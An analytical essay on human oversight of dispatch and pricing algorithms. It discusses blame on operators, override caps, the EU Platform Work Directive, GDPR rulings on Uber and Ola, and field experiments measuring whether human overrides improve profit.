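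Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame for an outcome despite having had limited control over the automated system that produced it. Her cases include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. That part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a notice of a session with Elish by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

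A dispatcher could easily end up in this position. Suppose a courier drives into floodwater on a route that the software chose and a dispatcher approved. She approved three hundred other routes that day, and her screen showed an ordinary 5-minute trip. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she lacked the knowledge that would make her responsible. But the firm can use the log of her approval to avoid questions about why its software had no flood data.

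Limiting a dispatcher's overrides would not solve the problem of blaming her for results she can't change. If she keeps her title and her name stays in the log, having less power makes the blame more unfair. The firm has to either give her enough control to justify the responsibility or stop holding her responsible for those results.

Green proposes a third course, putting the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it. For example, a city ambulance service that wanted software to assign its crews would first have to show that its dispatchers catch the software's mistakes. Otherwise, it could not rely on them as a safeguard.

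Green explicitly rejects leaving the decisions to autonomous algorithms, so a vendor who cites his evidence to justify removing dispatchers omits part of his argument. If people fail to correct a flawed algorithm, removing them leaves the flaw in place, and the right conclusion may be that the agency shouldn't use the algorithm.

Green's proposal is harder to apply to private firms. His survey covers government, although he extends the analysis beyond it in a footnote, and the public does not vote on a delivery company's routing software. A city could, however, ask for similar evidence when it licenses a ride-hailing firm. Another objection is practical: a service may have to run the software with dispatchers for some time to learn whether they can oversee it. A trial on past jobs, or in one district with the old method still available, would partly meet that objection.

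### When a limit set in advance helps

A firm that wants fewer individual overrides could instead set a fixed limit on what the software may decide. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) works out mathematically when such a limit improves an algorithm's decisions. In the paper's example, pricing software tells the manager of a petrol station to charge $5.10 a gallon. A nearby station charges $4.80, so the manager believes that anything above $5.00 is too much and sets the price at $5.00. The manager would have followed any recommendation below $5.00.

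Let X_a be the algorithm's decision and X_h the person's cap. The firm uses whichever is lower, min(X_a, X_h). Let l(x) be the loss from decision x, which never shrinks as x moves further from the best decision, x*. The average benefit of the cap is

E[(l(X_a) − l(X_h)) · 1(X_h ≤ X_a)]

Here E means the average, and the last term is 1 when the cap is at or below the algorithm's decision and 0 otherwise, so only the cases where the cap takes effect count. A cap at or above the best decision never does harm, though a very high one has no effect. A cap below the best decision can do harm by lowering decisions that were right.

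In the district with the concert, the software proposes a 30% surcharge. If the concert has been cancelled without the software registering it, the right surcharge is 10%, and a cap of 20% reduces the error from 20 points to 10. If the concert is going ahead, 30% is right and the cap creates an error of 10 points. If the loss is the square of the error, the cap reduces the loss by 300 on a cancelled night and adds 100 on any other. It therefore reduces the average loss only if the software has missed a cancellation on more than a quarter of the nights when it proposes 30%. Cancellations are surely rarer than that, so a permanent cap would do more harm than good. A dispatcher who lowers the surcharge only when she hears of a cancellation would do better.

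The general result in the paper is also unfavourable to human limits. If the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the person's limit does not, the limit usually brings no benefit once there is plenty of data. Chen and colleagues identify three exceptions:

- **The algorithm does not see a competitor's prices.** If two firms have tended to raise prices together, few customers left when prices rose, and the algorithm overestimates what it can charge. Matching the competitor's price when it is lower then increases revenue, unless the competitor is charging far too little. A ride-hailing firm whose software ignores a rival's fares could have this problem.
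- **The algorithm uses the wrong model.** It may fit a straight line to demand that really follows a curve, and more data will not correct that. A manager can keep its price close to the one that has earned the most so far. This does not always help. In the paper's illustration the best price is 4 and the manager allows anything from 4 to 6, but the fitted line gives a price of about 5.05, so the limit changes nothing.
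- **The data contain errors.** Suppose a fault has added 100 false requests to one in ten of a district's past records. The demand forecast will be 10 too high, however many records there are. If true demand never exceeds 120, a cap of 110 on the forecast can't make it less accurate. When true demand is 105, the cap lowers the forecast from 115 to 110 and halves the error. When it is 120, the forecast changes from 130 to 110 and is still wrong by 10. A cap of 100 would be too low, because it would then be wrong by 20.

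The model compares a capped algorithm with an uncapped one, but not with a dispatcher who is free to change anything, so it can't show that limits are better than open overrides. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues come closer to that comparison. People who could adjust forecasts freely did worse than those who could adjust them only slightly, but the participants had no private information. The petrol station example also shows that a good limit may depend on local knowledge, because somebody has to check the price round the corner.

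### Reviewing policies and sorting decisions

Another substitute is to review the software's rules instead of its individual decisions, which is the asynchronous control that Baum and Laux describe. For example, a firm might correct a travel time after a week of late pickups. The reviewer can take an hour without keeping a driver waiting and can check how the change affects the whole district, which answers the argument about side effects. But that week's customers have already waited, and a review helps little with one-off events because there is no pattern to find.

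A firm can also decide how much human involvement each class of decision should have. Bhattacharya proposes sorting decisions by how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone could undo it, how high the software's confidence is, and how familiar the situation is. Depending on the class, the software only recommends an action, acts and notifies a person, acts alone within set limits, or acts entirely alone. It could give one parcel to a different nearby driver without approval, but would need approval to move a whole shift's capacity. Locus claims that one unnamed customer raised its "execution rate" from 75% to 92% by automating routine decisions and leaving exceptions to people, but it gives no comparison that would show how much of the rise came from dividing the work this way.

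Sorting decisions by cost and reversibility is sensible and fits what Mitchell and colleagues say about saving people's attention, but it depends on classifying the decisions correctly. Reassigning a driver is easy to undo while he is parked and much harder once he has driven ten minutes the wrong way. A single class of job can also include both a trip to the shops and a trip to hospital.

The other two tests have the same weakness as letting software select the cases worth reviewing. They often rely on the software's own estimates of its confidence and of whether a situation is new, and those estimates can't account for a closure that is missing from its data. The dispatcher therefore needs to be able to step in even where the firm has decided that nobody is required to.

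### The case that no limit foresaw

Suppose a gas leak makes a district dangerous, and nobody has written a limit that covers gas leaks. Couriers keep driving in because every fare is below its cap, every route meets its constraints, and the software classes every delivery as routine. Bainbridge argued that operating procedures can't cover every possibility and that firms expect the operator to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

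*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her idea to human factors engineering. It argues that engineers in the field tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability to control, when it is an asset that most of their usual solutions need in order to work. Training, procedures and automation all depend on somebody adapting them to the day's conditions. That is a good reason to leave dispatchers some discretion, but it does not show that their improvisations are usually good, since the same discretion lets them send drivers on detours around a bridge that is open.

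People who favour limits can answer that the dispatcher should keep a broad power to halt the software. She can use it when she recognises that something is badly wrong, even if she has no better plan for every courier. In the bridge example, giving out jobs by hand took only one minute longer than the best override when the bridge was closed, and five minutes longer than the software's plan when the bridge was open. Limiting individual overrides but keeping the power to halt seems more defensible than banning overrides, because it restricts small changes, where side effects are easy to miss, and still lets the dispatcher respond to dangers that nobody predicted.

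A firm that limits overrides still needs a dispatcher who follows events closely enough to hear about the leak, and staff who can assign jobs without the software. Bainbridge's argument implies that both abilities will fade if nobody uses them, so the firm has to schedule regular practice in manual dispatch and keep enough people on each shift to take over when someone halts the software.

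## The view that oversight depends on authority, staffing and drivers' rights

A dispatcher may have a halt button and still have good reasons not to press it. Her manager may blame her for the lost time, or she may be the only person on the shift who could assign jobs by hand. Because of problems like these, supporters of a third view of oversight think that no screen makes oversight real unless the overseer has the authority to change a decision, enough time to examine it and protection from punishment for stepping in. They also want drivers to be able to get an explanation of a decision and ask a person to review it.

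The failures in Poland and Australia support this view's claim about the overseer, because pressure from managers kept many staff there from using powers they formally had.

Drivers' rights matter to oversight because drivers can notice mistakes that dispatchers miss. Suppose B refuses job 1 because he can see that the bridge is closed. The software still lists the trip as 5 minutes, so it records an unjustified refusal, and after several of these it suspends his account. Nothing on the dispatcher's screen looked wrong. If B has the right to learn the reasons for the suspension and explain his side to someone, the firm also finds out about the bridge. Without that right, he loses his income and the software keeps using the wrong travel time.

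The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, puts much of this view into law. It applies to firms that organise paid work at a customer's request through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. These decisions include those about access to work assignments and earnings, "including the pricing of individual assignments". The directive also covers software that only supports a person's decision. Most ride-hailing and delivery dispatch therefore falls under it, and Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many firms outside the gig economy may too.

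### What Article 10 gives the overseer

Article 10 requires a platform to oversee the individual decisions that its automated systems make or support. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how those decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. It must have enough staff for both tasks, with the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions".

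A firm could meet some of these requirements and fail others. If a reviewer can see that B's suspension was a mistake but only a regional director can lift it, she lacks authority. If she can lift it but has 400 other cases that day, the firm has too few staff. The directive doesn't specify how many people are enough. Checking all 2,000 assignments in the earlier example would take about 22 hours of work per shift, which would occupy three dispatchers full-time. Article 10 doesn't clearly require that, because it requires oversight of the decisions' impact, and a firm could argue that a well-chosen sample shows the impact adequately.

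Overseers also get protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment when they carry out their duties. This would help a dispatcher who cost the firm an evening's revenue by halting the system. It is less clear what happens to a dispatcher who is regularly careless with overrides. National laws and courts will have to decide when a firm may discipline her for poor work.

The protection may not reach the dispatcher. It covers the people the platform puts in charge of "oversight and evaluation", and Article 10 is about effects on workers, so a passenger's long wait is outside its purpose. A platform could give the role to a small compliance team that studies pay and suspensions, and leave the dispatcher who moves cars around with no special protection. A firm that wants its dispatcher to use her judgement should either appoint her to the role or promise her the same protection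 in her contract.

If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or shows that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the firm must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. For example, if drivers who live across the river get fewer jobs because the software overestimates their travel times, giving one of them an extra job would not fix the problem.

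Two years is a long interval when a business can change its pay formula overnight. The ongoing duty of oversight partly covers the time in between, and Article 9 requires the platform to inform workers before making changes that affect their working conditions.

### What Article 11 gives the driver

Under Article 11, a driver can get an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported. The platform must give it in plain language and without undue delay. The platform must also name a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the driver.

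More serious decisions, such as suspending an account, refusing to pay for completed work or changing a driver's contractual status, require written reasons no later than the day they take effect. To be of any use to B, the reasons would have to include that he refused three trips and that the software estimated 5 minutes for each. He could then point to the bridge. If the firm told him only that he had broken its standards, he would have nothing to correct.

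The driver or a representative can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. The correction can be due before the reply, because the text gives the platform two weeks from adopting a decision to correct it. If B asks for a review on day 10, the correction is due by day 14 and the reply by day 24. Under either deadline, a driver who depends on one app could go two weeks without income.

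The duty to correct is also limited to decisions that infringe rights. Sending B on a slow pickup because of a wrong travel time may be a poor decision without infringing any of his rights. He can ask why it happened and get an answer, but the directive does not entitle him to a better job.

Another limit is that Article 11 excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation that roughly means people or firms selling to consumers through an online intermediary. Some self-employed drivers might fall into this group, depending on how courts classify the app they use. Employment status is already in dispute across the industry. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that roughly a fifth of the EU's platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed.

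The directive also protects drivers who complain. A platform may not dismiss a driver for using these rights. If he presents facts suggesting that it did, the platform normally has to prove it had another reason. Without this protection, B might decide that asking about the bridge was too risky.

### Which decisions a human must take

Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any decision that causes equivalent harm. The directive does not require a human to make every decision.

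| Decision | Must a human take it? | What the driver can get |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a job or setting its pay | No, but the platform must oversee the system | An explanation, a contact person and a review on request |
| Refusing payment for completed work | Only if the harm is equivalent to losing the account | Written reasons by the day it takes effect, and a review on request |
| Restricting, suspending or ending an account | Yes | Written reasons by the day it takes effect, and a review on request |

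A person must therefore be in the loop for account decisions, while being on the loop is enough for ordinary job offers and pay. This division is sensible because a driver loses only a few minutes to a bad job offer and soon gets another, while a suspension can take away his income. Suspensions are also much rarer, so a person has time to read the file.

"Equivalent" harm will be difficult to judge. Suppose the software leaves B's account open but offers him nothing for a week. Each missing offer is an ordinary assignment decision, but together they have the same effect as a suspension. A platform that did this to avoid a human decision would be hard to catch by reviewing one job at a time, which is one reason for the evaluations to examine patterns.

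The rule also does not specify what the human must do. An employee who confirms forty suspensions in ten minutes has formally made forty decisions. Courts and regulators have already dealt with this problem under data protection law.

### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. A firm can avoid the rule if a human takes a real part in the decision. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that under European guidelines this involvement must be more than symbolic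 and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each driver after a fraud signal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court held that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not given the drivers a hearing, and the court had no examples of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

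WageIndicator's summary ends by saying the opposite, that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. This appears to be a mistake, since *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, also reports the court's finding that the decision was based solely on automated decision-making. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

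The ruling matters for dispatch because it required Uber to show what its team did and how that could change the outcome, not just that the team existed. Hearing from the driver would have been strong evidence, because he may be the only person who can explain why an odd-looking trip was innocent.

The other cases dealt with more routine decisions, including how Uber matches drivers with passengers and calculates fares, and how Ola scores drivers for fraud risk. The court counted these as automated decisions too, so human involvement did not take them outside Article 22. Metikoš reports that the court ordered the firms to disclose the factors behind such decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The firms could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but they still had to give an explanation.

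The court also decided that the GDPR gives drivers this information only about solely automated decisions. Oddly, a firm must explain to B how its software works if the software alone suspends him, but may owe him less if it adds a capable reviewer. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The Platform Work Directive resolves this problem for the workers it covers by giving them explanations of decisions that software only supported.

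Job offers and pay may still cause a conflict between the two laws. The foundation WIE International has brought a collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and assigning rides without human intervention, and that no exception applies. Economists hired by the foundation preliminarily estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year.

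These are allegations, and the estimate comes from one side in the dispute. But if the claim succeeds, platforms could not keep pay automated just by complying with the directive, because it leaves workers' other EU rights in place. Platforms would also need either a valid exception or meaningful human involvement in a huge number of small decisions.

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a food delivery firm owned by Glovo, €2.6 million. The firm had not properly told its riders how the system worked and had no procedure for them to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions, including ones that cut some riders off from work. In 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho a further €5 million and again found that riders lacked these safeguards. This differs from the Uber case, in which the court doubted the quality of the human check.

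In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act also relaxed the restriction on such decisions. A firm can generally automate a decision that doesn't use especially sensitive data, such as health records, as long as the person can learn about it, respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British platform might therefore suspend B automatically and offer him a human review afterwards, whereas the EU directive requires a human to take the decision.

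Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, for example by overriding an output or stopping the system. A recital published by artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that these people need the competence, training and authority to do this, much as in the directive.

Whether dispatch software is high-risk depends on what it does. The Act's list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, such as ambulance dispatch. It also covers systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A ride-hailing system that gives fewer jobs to drivers who often refuse them would fit that description, but one that considers only distance and vehicle size probably would not. Software that sets drivers' pay is a harder case, because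 the list also covers decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship.

The EU has postponed the duties for systems on this list to 2 December 2027, a year after the deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law. Compliance will also be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

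### Three months of oversight work

None of these laws can ensure that overseers will find the work worth doing well. To learn how such a job feels over time, Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They started from five design considerations that came out of the earlier workshops on grading student tests:

- Stimulating work uses a variety of skills and has a purpose the overseer can see.
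- Mastery comes from understanding the AI and one's own role, and from getting feedback on one's performance.
- Autonomous work leaves the overseer some choice about how and when to do it.
- Relational work connects her with colleagues and with the people her decisions affect.
- Tolerable work has a manageable load and a clear division of roles between her and the AI.

The tutors worked on a statistics course where 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team also used four questionnaires and held workshops after six and twelve weeks.

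At the first workshop, tutors described the work as boring and tiring. They were most concerned that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. They were fairly content with their workload and freedom.

In week 9, the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

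The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery higher and one rated it the same. Despite the praise for the sharing page, all but one rated the work as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made tutors more aware of how little contact the task offered.

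In the second workshop, all eight tutors still raised doubts about their impact. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left the tutors with hardly any influence, even though their interface had improved. Faas and colleagues argue that if an overseer's interventions don't affect the system's behaviour, the oversight itself is flawed, and that a better interface cannot make up for this.

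The tutors also noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but someone responsible for the system has to choose the standard. A dispatcher needs the same kind of decision from her employer. She may be able to save four minutes across a batch by giving one driver his third long, unpaid pickup in a row, but she can't learn from a display whether the firm wants that.

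This is useful evidence about how oversight work feels, but it does not show whether the tutors became better at finding errors. The study had no comparison group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. The interface and the assistant changed at the same time, so either could have caused the rise in mastery.

The findings apply most directly to people who review past assignments, such as the staff who carry out Article 10 evaluations. They too read many similar cases and may never learn what happened to their comments. The tutors could skip most of the 2,493 conversations and choose when to read the rest, but a live dispatcher has to act before B reaches the bridge. Faas and colleagues expect live overseers to have less control over their time and to lose focus when little happens, though they did not test this.

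A dispatcher should have less reason to doubt her impact when she moves a job, because she can watch B turn round on the map. She may doubt it again when she tells another team that a travel time is wrong and hears nothing back. The tutors also faced no obvious penalty for criticising the assistant, so their experience can't show how fear of dismissal affects an overseer.

### Which countries have acted

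EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania brought the total to four by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive.

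The delay affects drivers because they generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. In most of the EU, B would still have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The Brussels Times reported that, at the deadline, the Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively".

The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers. The organisation suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026),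 Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute calls the delay neither surprising nor dramatic, especially in countries with recent or coming elections. She worries more that some governments will use the new laws to reduce existing protections, and names the Czech Republic as a serious risk.

National laws will also differ. According to Legal 500, Poland's draft goes well beyond the minimum, with detailed reporting duties and a procedure for labour inspectors to reclassify workers as employees. Estonia chose a minimal version. In July 2026 the business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti reported that its bill would require human involvement in decisions such as blocking an account or restricting payments, and would let workers demand a review if a platform broke that rule.

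### Cost and delay

The delivery firm Wolt told Delovye Vedomosti that it welcomed Estonia's minimal version of these rules because extra requirements would have created an unjustified administrative burden. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, based on interviews with employment lawyers at Littler, predicts that the stricter rules on automated systems will be challenging in some countries.

The cost of reviews depends mainly on how many drivers ask for one. In an invented example, 1% of the 2,000 assignments in a shift lead to a request, and each request takes half an hour to answer. At €30 an hour, the ten hours of work cost €300, or 15 cents per assignment. If 10% led to a request, the cost would be €1.50 per assignment, which could be a large part of what a platform earns from a cheap delivery. The platform therefore has an interest in giving clear explanations at the start and correcting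 errors that affect many drivers. If fixing the travel time over the bridge prevents fifty complaints, it saves 25 hours of work.

Supporters of the rules can also reply that mistakes already cost money, and that drivers pay for many of them. A suspended driver loses income whether or not the firm employs someone to check the decision. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, defended the new duties in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026), saying that an algorithm must not be able to take away a person's livelihood. The same report quotes Kaire Holts, a researcher on platform work, who saw strong lobbying by platforms and no worker representatives in the debate, so the platforms' account of the burden has probably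 received more attention than the drivers' account of the harm.

The objection about delay is stronger in emergencies. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver seems drunk, software could block the account immediately, but under the directive a human has to decide. Article 10 has no explicit exception for urgent cases. A large platform can keep someone on duty all night, and reading one report takes a minute or two. A small firm may struggle to provide night cover. It could perhaps let the software withhold new jobs until somebody arrives, since job offers may stay automated, but a long wait would begin to look like a suspension.

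The rules need not slow down ordinary assignments. B's next job can still arrive within seconds, and he can ask about it later. But because he asks afterward, his rights will rarely improve that job. A review two weeks later can restore his account or correct the travel time for other drivers, but only a dispatcher who acts at once can keep him away from the bridge.

It is also unclear whether overseers with more authority and better protection make better decisions. The court rulings describe checks that failed, and the tutors reported how their work felt. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, with particular attention to intermediaries and the rules on employment status, but it is not specifically required to assess whether human overrides have improved results.

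## Whether overrides improve prices, routes and assignments

To find out whether its dispatchers' overrides help, a firm needs to know how the same jobs would have gone under the software's own plan. Comparing the jobs dispatchers changed with the jobs they left alone doesn't show this. On the night of a flood, most pickups near the river run late, including the ones a dispatcher has improved, so her overrides look bad next to ordinary pickups across town. The surest method is to let dispatchers propose changes as usual and block some of them at random.

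Retailers have run a few experiments of roughly this kind. Participants managed stock and discounts instead of drivers, so the results apply to dispatch only by analogy, but they are still better evidence than a manager's impression of the dispatchers' skill.

### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report on a retailer of replacement car parts. The merchants who managed its products could override a data-driven tool's decisions about stock. These were output overrides, because the merchants replaced the tool's decisions with their own. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

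The merchants' overrides raised profit on products in the growth stage and lowered it on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for a new part, while the merchant might already have heard that garages were asking for it. For a part that had sold steadily for ten years, the merchant probably knew little that was not in the data.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested input overrides, also at a chain selling spare parts. Merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to make its decisions. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without the merchants' changes.

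According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecast for about four in five established products.

Most of those changes made little difference to profit. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin and divided them into ten equal groups. The top group, which brought in 62% of the gross margin, accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit from human adjustments, and the top two together accounted for 97%. In the third and fourth groups from the bottom, the adjustments significantly reduced profit. The merchants could have kept nearly all of the gain by adjusting only the top fifth of the products, which is encouraging for a dispatcher who has time to check only a third of her jobs.

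### How accurate a correction has to be

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a person's correction makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let η be the amount the merchant adds. The error after the correction is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

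The second term is the scatter that the merchant's corrections add. The covariance in the last term is negative when the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The corrections therefore help only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). A merchant can have private information and still make the forecasts worse if the corrections vary too much from case to case.

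In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. The covariance divided by the variance of the changes is −0.87, which means that when merchants raised a forecast by 10 units, true demand averaged about 8.7 units above the algorithm's figure. The change would have been an improvement at any average above 5 units.

The same calculation applies to travel times. Suppose a dispatcher adds 10 minutes to every trip over the bridge when she hears of police nearby. If the real delay averages 8.7 minutes, her corrections make the estimates much better. If it averages 4 minutes, they make the estimates worse, even though she is right that the trips take longer. An exaggerated correction still helps if it is less than twice the average delay.

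A more accurate estimate does not always produce a better decision, and Kesavan and colleagues stress that forecast accuracy and profit can diverge. In the three-driver example from the first section, raising the estimate for B's trip to job 1 from 5 minutes to 8 leaves the software's plan unchanged, so nobody arrives any sooner even if the new estimate is more accurate.

### Are input overrides better than output overrides?

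The loss of 5.77% and the gain of 4.92% may not be enough to conclude that people should correct inputs and leave outputs alone. There is good reason to expect that correcting inputs works better, though, because the software still works out how the other drivers should move after someone corrects an input.

But the two experiments differed in more than the kind of override. They tested different tools, and people have more to correct when a forecast is poor. The merchants may also have had different skills or incentives. Neither experiment assigned some merchants to change inputs and others to change outputs, as a fair comparison would require. The percentages also can't be added together, because each is relative to a different baseline.

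In both experiments, human changes did especially well on growth products. The second experiment had only 521 of these, but the benefit on them was far larger than on established products. So part of the explanation may be that people help where the software has little past data to learn from, whether they change its inputs or its outputs.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editors' overview in the journal *Management Science*, summarises laboratory experiments that compare the two kinds of override more directly. In these eight experiments, Flicker (2025) studied managers who have information that an inventory system lacks. Flicker's method takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for known biases and converts it into a range of likely demand, from which the system can calculate an order. This did better than either letting managers place the order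 themselves or using the algorithm alone. The result favours input overrides, although some of the advantage may come from correcting the managers' biases and not from asking them for a forecast instead of an order.

On this evidence, a firm should make input overrides the first choice when a dispatcher knows a fact that the software has a field for, such as the length of a trip. It still needs output overrides for facts that the software has no field for. If the dispatcher knows that the passenger at job 1 is seriously ill, for example, and can't record it, she has to move the driver herself.

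### Blocking price overrides at random

The closest test of price overrides comes from Zalando, a large online fashion retailer. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that sets a discount for each product in each country. Its prices take effect unless a category manager overrides them, so the managers are on the loop. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices. Managers could only lower a product's price, and had to choose the same discount for every country.

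The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the company predicted how each override would affect the profit margin and included only the half with the worse predicted effects. It then blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers. On those products, prices were 30% higher than they would otherwise have been, sales were 65% lower and profit was 237% higher. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because some of the products were losing money, which lowered the baseline.

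That result shows that the overrides Zalando expected to be bad were bad. The second experiment was a fairer test of overrides in general because the company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. It covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Among products that would have had an override, sales fell by 39% and revenue by 38%, but profit did not change significantly.

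Huelden and colleagues divided these overrides by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The managers knew a lot about fashion trends, which are hard to put into data. But they set a single discount for all countries, which ignored differences the algorithm could take into account.

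Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, suggest that a firm block the overrides its software predicts will do badly and accept the rest. This might suit a retailer that makes millions of similar decisions. For a dispatcher, such a filter has the same weakness as letting software choose which cases are worth reviewing. When she assigns A to job 1 because the bridge is closed, the software still estimates B's trip at 5 minutes, so the filter would reject her change as a loss of four minutes and send B to the bridge.

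Zalando's managers also had information that the algorithm lacked, and the predictions still separated their better overrides from their worse ones on average. A dispatch firm could use such a prediction as a warning. The dispatcher would see that her change appears to add four minutes and would have to confirm it. This would give her a chance to remember the other jobs while leaving the decision to her.

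### Salespeople who adjust a recommended price

*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, by Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, analysed 2.1 million car loans that an American lender approved from 2009 onwards. The lender proposed an interest rate for each loan, and the car dealer could negotiate a different one with the buyer. On loans without a manufacturer's subsidy, where dealers had real freedom, they changed the rate 60% of the time and raised it about twice as often as they lowered it.

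Nobody randomised these changes, so Phillips and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without them. Dealers tend to offer lower rates to buyers who might walk away, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each rate from the recorded facts of the loan and from rates on similar loans in other regions. They attributed the difference between the predicted and actual rates to what the dealer knew about the buyer. With this correction, they estimated that a 1% rise in the rate reduced acceptances in the safest group of borrowers by 1.10%, rather than 0.38%.

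Using the corrected estimates, they calculated that the dealers' adjustments had raised profit by about 11%, and that a central system using nationwide data to set the best rate for each loan could have raised it by up to another 20%. As a check, they ran the same analysis on an online lender whose staff couldn't negotiate, and the correction made no significant difference. That supports their interpretation, but no buyer saw the optimised rates, so the 20% is only a model estimate. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, a pricing software company.

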